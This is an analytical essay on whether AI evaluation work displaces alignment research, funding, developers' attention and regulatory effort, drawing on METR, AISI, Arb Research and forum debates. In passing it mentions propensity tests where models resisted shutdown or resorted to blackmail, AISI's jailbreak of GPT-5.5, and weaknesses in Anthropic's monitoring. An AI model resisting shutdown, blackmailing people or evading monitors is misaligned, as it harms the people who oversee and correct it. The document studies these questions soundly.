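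However, outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk and to say where they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and even METR and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain what some of the evidence meant.

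The redactions limit how useful the assessment is to outsiders, though they may be justified, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the risk the assessment was meant to measure. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics had already questioned whether METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff employee-like access, but this is also at the company's discretion.

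Embedded assessments are also slow compared with the tests they supplement. AISI can run a light automated evaluation in a few days, while METR needed four people and 11 weeks to study one question at one company. Anthropic finished training two more unreleased models between August and October, so the systems METR was assessing changed while it worked.

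## Does evaluation work displace work that would reduce risk?

No available data directly measure how much evaluation work displaces work that would reduce risk, so any answer has to rest on indirect evidence. Evaluation organisations have grown quickly since 2023, but the rest of safety research has grown too, so it seems unlikely that it has lost many researchers to evaluations. Displacement of political effort is more plausible, because lawmakers have sometimes accepted testing and disclosure in place of limits on what companies may release.

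### What crowding out requires

Evaluation work competes with other safety work only if both draw on the same limited resources. If a foundation has $10 million for AI safety and spends $7 million on evaluations, $3 million remains for everything else. If a government pays for a $7 million testing programme out of general taxation, alignment researchers lose funding only if they would otherwise have received that money.

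Even within one pool, the loss may be smaller than it looks, because some of the people hired would not otherwise have worked on reducing risk. Suppose an evaluation group hires ten people, of whom four would otherwise have worked on alignment or safeguards and six would have taken ordinary software jobs. The displacement rate is 40%, so if alignment and safeguards researchers are equally valuable, the hiring does more good than harm as long as each evaluator contributes more than 0.4 times as much to safety as one of those researchers. If all ten would have done risk-reducing work, each evaluator has to contribute more than a researcher would have.

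The rate probably differs between researchers, grants, developers' attention and political effort, so each needs separate treatment.

### Researchers

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. He made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

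He classed three organisations as evaluation bodies: METR with 31 technical staff, Apollo Research with 19 and AISI with 50. Their staff make up about 17% of the 604 technical staff in his list. He dates all three to 2023, so they account for roughly a third of the growth since his 2022 estimate. That is a lot for one kind of work, but most of the growth was elsewhere. The organisations he classed under interpretability had about 120 staff.

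These figures are rough because McAleese gave each organisation a single category. He put all 40 people he counted at Anthropic under interpretability, although the company also tests models, and all 50 at AISI under evaluations, although AISI also does alignment research. The totals may also be too low. One reader pointed out that McAleese had repeatedly revised his figures for past years upwards, and suggested the true number could be 50–100% higher.

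Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates staff by type of work instead. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and the numbers below should not be added up because the categories overlap.

| Type of work | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Adjusting models' behaviour through training ("iterative alignment") | More than 500 |
| Capability evaluations, including some propensity tests | 100 or more |
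| Red-teaming | 100 or more |
| Safeguards such as classifiers and monitors | 100 or more |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning | 10–100 |
| Evaluations of scheming | 30–60 |
| Control | 5–50 |
| Evaluations of autonomy | 10–50 |
| Evaluations of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction | 10–50 |
| Several theoretical alignment agendas | 1–10 each |

Whether evaluation looks dominant depends on what counts as alignment. Evaluation work is much smaller than the work of the developers' training teams, but at least ten times as large as any of those theoretical agendas.

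METR and its former parent, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrate the second contrast. ARC now concentrates on theory, and McAleese counted 4 people there and 31 at METR. But ARC is looking for mathematical explanations of neural networks that predict when an unusual input will cause extreme behaviour, and someone who is good at building software tasks for METR may have little to offer that project. Staff also move out of evaluation. For example, two of Apollo's co-founders left for Goodfire, an interpretability company.

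Evaluation looks even smaller when measured by published papers. An automated classification of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 found 2,328 about AI safety. Of these, 657 were on interpretability, 457 on alignment training, 199 on safeguards and only 55 on dangerous-capability evaluations. The 2026 figures leave out one conference that had not yet taken place.

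Evaluators often publish reports and blog posts instead of conference papers, so the figure of 55 understates their output. Publication habits distort other comparisons too. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), the companion website to Arb Research's review, lists 34 papers on capability evaluations, while the review itself lists 6 on safeguards, even though Arb put the staff at 100 or more in each area. Much safeguards work happens inside companies, which may have little reason to publish it, so evaluation work is easier for outsiders to see.

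The conference data suggest that the supply of researchers is not fixed. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of all accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, and most of the growth came from people without a detectable link to the established safety organisations or funders. If evaluation teams hire mainly from the established community, newcomers may be replacing some of the researchers who move to evaluation. The newcomers may not have the same skills, though, and a paper on making chatbots refuse requests more reliably may do little to reduce the most severe risks.

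### Grants and government money

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work. According to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, it spent about $50 million on AI safety in 2024, 68% of it on evaluations and benchmarking. That would be about $34 million, leaving $16 million for all other AI safety work.

If the 68% is right, it is the most suggestive figure for crowding out. But it comes from a machine-generated wiki and deserves little weight without the underlying list of grants. Benchmarks can also measure honesty or resistance to attack, so the share for capability evaluations could be much lower. In 2025 the same funder offered $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, which suggests it isn't interested only in measurement.

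Funding for AI safety is also growing fast. *ai safety funder bulletin*, a running list of grant-makers, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety donations at $400 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026. It projects that Longview Philanthropy will go from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million. The list may count some of this money twice, because funders give to one another's projects. Its figures for Coefficient Giving are also hard to reconcile with the wiki's, since together they would imply an eightfold increase in one year. The two sources probably count different things.

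When budgets grow this quickly, a grant for evaluations doesn't have to take money from one for alignment. A funder may have more money than good proposals, and too few people who can do the work or judge it. Coefficient Giving had about 70 staff on AI safety and made 226 grants in 2025. If evaluation proposals are easier to assess, they could still get funded first, while an unusual but promising theory project waits for a reviewer who understands it.

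Another objection is that evaluations of current models are product safety work, which companies have a commercial reason to pay for, so philanthropists who fund them are mostly saving AI developers money. This is a fair point about routine tests that developers would run anyway. It is weaker for outside evaluations, because evaluators who depend on developers' fees have conflicts of interest that donations can help them avoid. The objection also applies to much alignment work, since companies want models that follow instructions.

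Of the money spent on evaluations, government funding is the least likely to have been diverted from alignment research. British ministers gave AISI roughly $80 million a year so that the state could test advanced AI for itself. Without a testing institute, they would have been very unlikely to give the same sum to alignment theorists.

AISI has brought some public money into alignment. It has an alignment team and a funding programme called the Alignment Project. Arb Research also lists it as a funder of two small theoretical agendas. In one, 5–10 people try to prove that a safety method would work if it had enough data and computing power. In the other, about three people are developing a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and of what it means for them to be aligned. A government with no interest in testing would probably have funded neither, so in this case testing seems to have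 added to alignment work rather than displaced it, though on a small scale compared with the testing budget.

### Developers' attention

Evaluation and alignment teams at the same company compete for staff, computing power and managers' time. According to Arb Research, safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five developers it compares, and less than 1% at one of them.

Management chooses to keep that share small, so a company that says it can't afford both evaluators and alignment researchers is putting other work first. If a company had 5,000 employees, 150 of them in safety, moving 1% of the others to safety would add about 48 people, an increase of nearly a third.

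Evaluators might still displace other safety researchers within whatever share of resources safety gets, though. There is some circumstantial evidence of this at OpenAI. Arb Research found that a large amount of the company's public safety work is in its system cards, which are about 60 pages long. It also found no public alignment agenda at OpenAI and no named successor to Superalignment, the company's former team for aligning AI systems far more capable than people. Such a company could look busy on safety because it publishes many test results.

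The same review lists OpenAI papers on teaching models to reason about safety rules and on training them not to scheme, so the company still does risk-reducing research. Nothing shows that writing system cards caused Superalignment to disappear.

Anthropic's experience suggests that evaluation work can also encourage work that reduces risk, because the company developed better classifiers partly to comply with its ASL-3 standard. When a policy requires a protection once a model reaches a capability threshold, evaluation results can give the safeguards team a stronger claim on staff and computing power. If a company promises only to test and report, the evaluators may be the only ones who get more resources.

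### Political effort

The ControlAI adviser whose 2026 essay questioned whether outside tests had ever held back a release also argues more broadly that evaluation work diverts people from regulation. He starts from Apollo Research's assumptions that the law will require outside audits and action on worrying results. He thinks no such law exists, so he finds it astonishing that people worried about extinction work on evaluations instead of campaigning for one. He considers it plausible that evaluation work should stop altogether.

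His other main charge is that the burden of proof falls on the wrong side. In 2023 leading AI researchers warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagreed widely about how likely this was, when it might happen and how to prevent it. He argues that with so much at stake and so little agreement, companies should have to prove that their research won't kill everyone. Evaluators in effect accept that a company may carry on unless someone shows that a particular model is dangerous, and the public pays for that search through charities and government agencies.

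Commenters on the essay replied that laws do exist, citing the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and laws in Texas and South Korea. One thought evaluators had often played a key part in getting such rules passed. Another described regulation as a chicken-and-egg problem, because lawmakers find it hard to require a test that nobody knows how to run. Lawmakers could instead set up a powerful agency first and let it work out the details, but that takes more political will and could produce a slow bureaucracy that achieves little.

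These replies are right about the laws but only partly answer him, because he wants a ban on developing dangerous capabilities and none of the laws contains one. The American state laws mostly require companies to keep their own promises.

The history of those laws somewhat supports the diversion argument. California moved from the vetoed SB 1047 to SB 53, and New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect. In both states, measurement or disclosure replaced a limit on releases, though this doesn't show that evaluators caused either change.

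On the burden of proof, one commenter pointed out that new products are normally legal until legislators restrict them, so campaigners have to persuade legislators whether or not evaluations exist. American drug companies could once sell almost anything they liked. In 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster, Congress required them to prove that their drugs were safe and effective. Earlier laws had already helped make a strong regulator possible.

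The drug example also shows that the burden of proof depends on the rules around a test, not on the test itself. The law makes a drug company run clinical trials and persuade the regulator. Under the EU's Code of Practice, AI developers similarly have to justify their judgement that a model's risk is acceptable. If an outside group has to find a danger before anyone acts, the burden falls on the public, even if the questions and tasks are the same. The adviser's objection is therefore stronger against voluntary testing than against evaluation itself.

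Behind this is a deeper disagreement about whether AI development can be halted. Capability evaluations can't currently show that a highly capable model is safe, so a law that actually required companies to prove safety would probably halt the most advanced development. The adviser would welcome that, whereas many evaluators assume that development will continue and try to make it less dangerous. Someone who thinks a halt is achievable has much more reason to see evaluation as a diversion than someone who thinks a halt is out of reach.

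Evaluations might also reduce political attention to AI risk by reassuring people. One commenter, who thought the essay overstated its case, suggested that evaluators like their work partly because it seems cooperative, since nobody should mind hearing the facts. But a minister who hears that today's model can't cause a catastrophe may relax, and later wish that someone had pushed harder. The commenter thought it could be more helpful to share mainly the information that makes people take the risk seriously, but admitted that this was not a solid basis for decisions. Sharing results selectively would be a bad policy for an evaluator, because ministers would soon stop believing the alarming ones.

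The adviser makes a similar complaint about evaluators' silence on extinction. He searched three evaluators' websites for the word "extinction" and found no results for AISI, two for METR and one for Apollo. He thinks outsiders take this as a sign that the situation isn't urgent. The search is weak evidence, since METR's mission statement refers to "catastrophic risks", which most readers would find alarming.

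He doesn't reject all testing. He says ControlAI still uses results from propensity tests in which models resisted being shut down or resorted to blackmail. He also recommends ControlAI to donors and job-seekers as an alternative to evaluation, which is at least some evidence that the two compete for some of the same people and money. It doesn't show how many evaluators would become campaigners if they changed jobs.

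### Does the field choose easy problems?

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (late 2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth argued more generally that most of the field works on problems that are easy to make progress on, whether or not humanity must solve them to survive. He compared these researchers to a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

He illustrated how this could happen with two imaginary newcomers. Alice tries to work out how to get an AI to reveal what it knows even when people can't check its answers. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces modest but visible results, so he keeps going and his funders keep paying. Funders can see Bob's progress more easily than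 they can judge its importance.

This process could change a field considerably without anyone poaching staff. Suppose 100 researchers start out, half on problems like Alice's and half on easier problems like Bob's. If 60% of the first group and 20% of the second give up each year, 8 of the first group and 32 of the second remain after two years. Four-fifths of the remaining researchers would then be working on the easier problems.

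Capability evaluations fit Wentworth's description well because testers can produce a clear result within weeks, although he doesn't single them out and Bob's debate research is itself alignment work. He also suggests that developers favour safety thinkers whose ideas allow them to keep racing. A company can adopt a test more easily than a theory that implies it should stop, which may partly explain why evaluations spread so fast.

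Wentworth could be right about the field without evaluation crowding out harder research. Alice gave up because she was stuck, and closing every evaluation group would not have helped her. Wentworth believes that progress on the core problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, and that the usual recruits from student clubs don't have them. If so, most evaluators could not have done the research he considers most important, so evaluation displaces little of it.

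*The Field of AI Alignment* also assumes its main claim and refers readers to earlier posts for the arguments. One reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible prioritisation, since researchers should prefer problems they can make progress on. Another found his account insightful but thought people could do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the whole problem. Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

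In June 2026 two AI safety researchers argued more starkly in a forum post, *PSA*, that almost nobody was working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. The exceptions they named were ARC, parts of Google DeepMind, some scattered academics and independent researchers, and probably a new organisation called Sequent. They classed capability evaluations, control and policy as indirect work, but did not claim that this division of labour was a mistake. Neither researcher worked on alignment, and they later called their original title unnecessarily provocative.

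One commenter estimated that a few hundred people were doing direct alignment work. This count included research on interpretability, on how training carries over to new situations, and on supervising models at tasks that people struggle to check. Commenters disagreed mostly about whether methods for today's models will help with much more capable ones. The first commenter thought many would, but another suspected that people who work on current systems drift towards methods that succeed only because those systems are weak.

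If the second view is right, very few people are working on the hardest part of the problem, but that wouldn't show that evaluation drew others away. Another explanation in the discussion is that developers built capable language models through trial and error with huge amounts of data and computing power, without a deep theory of intelligence. Theorists who had expected such a theory to guide alignment then struggled to see where their work fitted in. They may have left theory for this reason, even without job offers in evaluation.

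Some testimony in the discussion suggests that the field has shifted towards measurement. The commenter who counted a few hundred researchers had seen a big increase in work on methods for detecting and mitigating possible misalignment, relative to work on building aligned systems. Part of the motive was a belief that better examples of misalignment would make alignment easier to improve. The commenter thought it very plausible that better scientific understanding and measurement tools were "most of the action", and recommended deliberately creating misaligned models to study.

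This argument is a good defence of propensity evaluations, because someone who wants to train honest models needs a way to tell whether they are honest. It is a much weaker defence of capability evaluations, because testing whether a model can break into a network doesn't help an alignment researcher train it not to try.

### Detecting and fixing

Evaluators often reply to the charge of crowding out that the two kinds of work need each other. The simplest version of this argument treats harm averted as a product:

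harm averted = chance of detecting a danger × chance of fixing it once detected

Suppose, using invented numbers, that evaluators detect half of all dangers and developers fix a tenth of those, averting 5% of the harm.

| Chance of detecting | Chance of fixing | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

If a problem has a 0.5 chance of being detected and a 0.1 chance of being fixed once detected, raising detection to 0.8 increases the chance that it is both detected and fixed by 0.03, while raising fixing to 0.2 increases it by 0.05. If detection is already at 0.8, the same improvement in fixing adds 0.08. Better evaluations therefore make risk-reducing work more valuable, and a field that neglected either kind of work would do badly.

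Evaluators are right that their work raises the return on fixing, but fixing is weaker than detection at the starting point, and the improvement in fixing does more good, as their critics say. The next dollar should therefore go to fixing unless the improvement in detection costs less than three-fifths as much. That is possible, since an automated test can be cheap and a new alignment method may take years.

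The chance of fixing a danger also has two parts, because someone has to find a remedy and a company has to use it. A figure of 0.1 could mean that a remedy exists half the time and companies use it in a fifth of those cases. Doubling either part would double the harm averted. The Belfer Center found that companies publicly responded to only 14% of significant findings. Many fixes probably go unannounced, but the figure suggests that companies' unwillingness to act may be limiting how many dangers get fixed. Where companies are unwilling, another paper on safeguards would achieve little, while a law requiring them to act could achieve a lot. This gives some support to the ControlAI adviser's preference for regulation, though evaluations would still be useful because regulators would need findings to act on.

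The formula leaves out remedies that don't depend on detecting a danger first. A company could secure every model's weights, or use a training method that made all its models trustworthy. Suppose such measures prevented 5% of the harm and the original process averted 5% of the rest. The total would be 9.75%, almost as much as if the chance of fixing a detected danger had doubled. The argument that evaluation and alignment depend on each other is therefore weakest for alignment research that aims to prevent dangerous tendencies from arising. A company that used such a training method would still need propensity evaluations to check that it had worked.

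Measuring a failure does sometimes help researchers reduce it, because they have a specific target and can rerun the test to see whether a remedy helped. In an August 2026 study by Anthropic, AI systems that carry out research mitigated ten failures that tests had measured. But these tests measured how models tend to behave, so the study supports behavioural testing more than it supports capability evaluations.

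Safeguard tests can also guide repairs. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 and the weaknesses METR found in Anthropic's monitoring showed engineers where to look. Engineers can learn from a high score on a hacking test that they need protections, but not which ones will work.

Capability evaluations can guide repair more directly when the remedy is to remove the capability. Researchers who work on unlearning try to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Others filter such material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Arb Research estimates that 10–50 people work on each approach. Both groups need capability evaluations to find out whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to elicit. The review's list of criticisms of unlearning includes a paper arguing that existing evaluations of the technique are inconclusive, so better elicitation would help these researchers.
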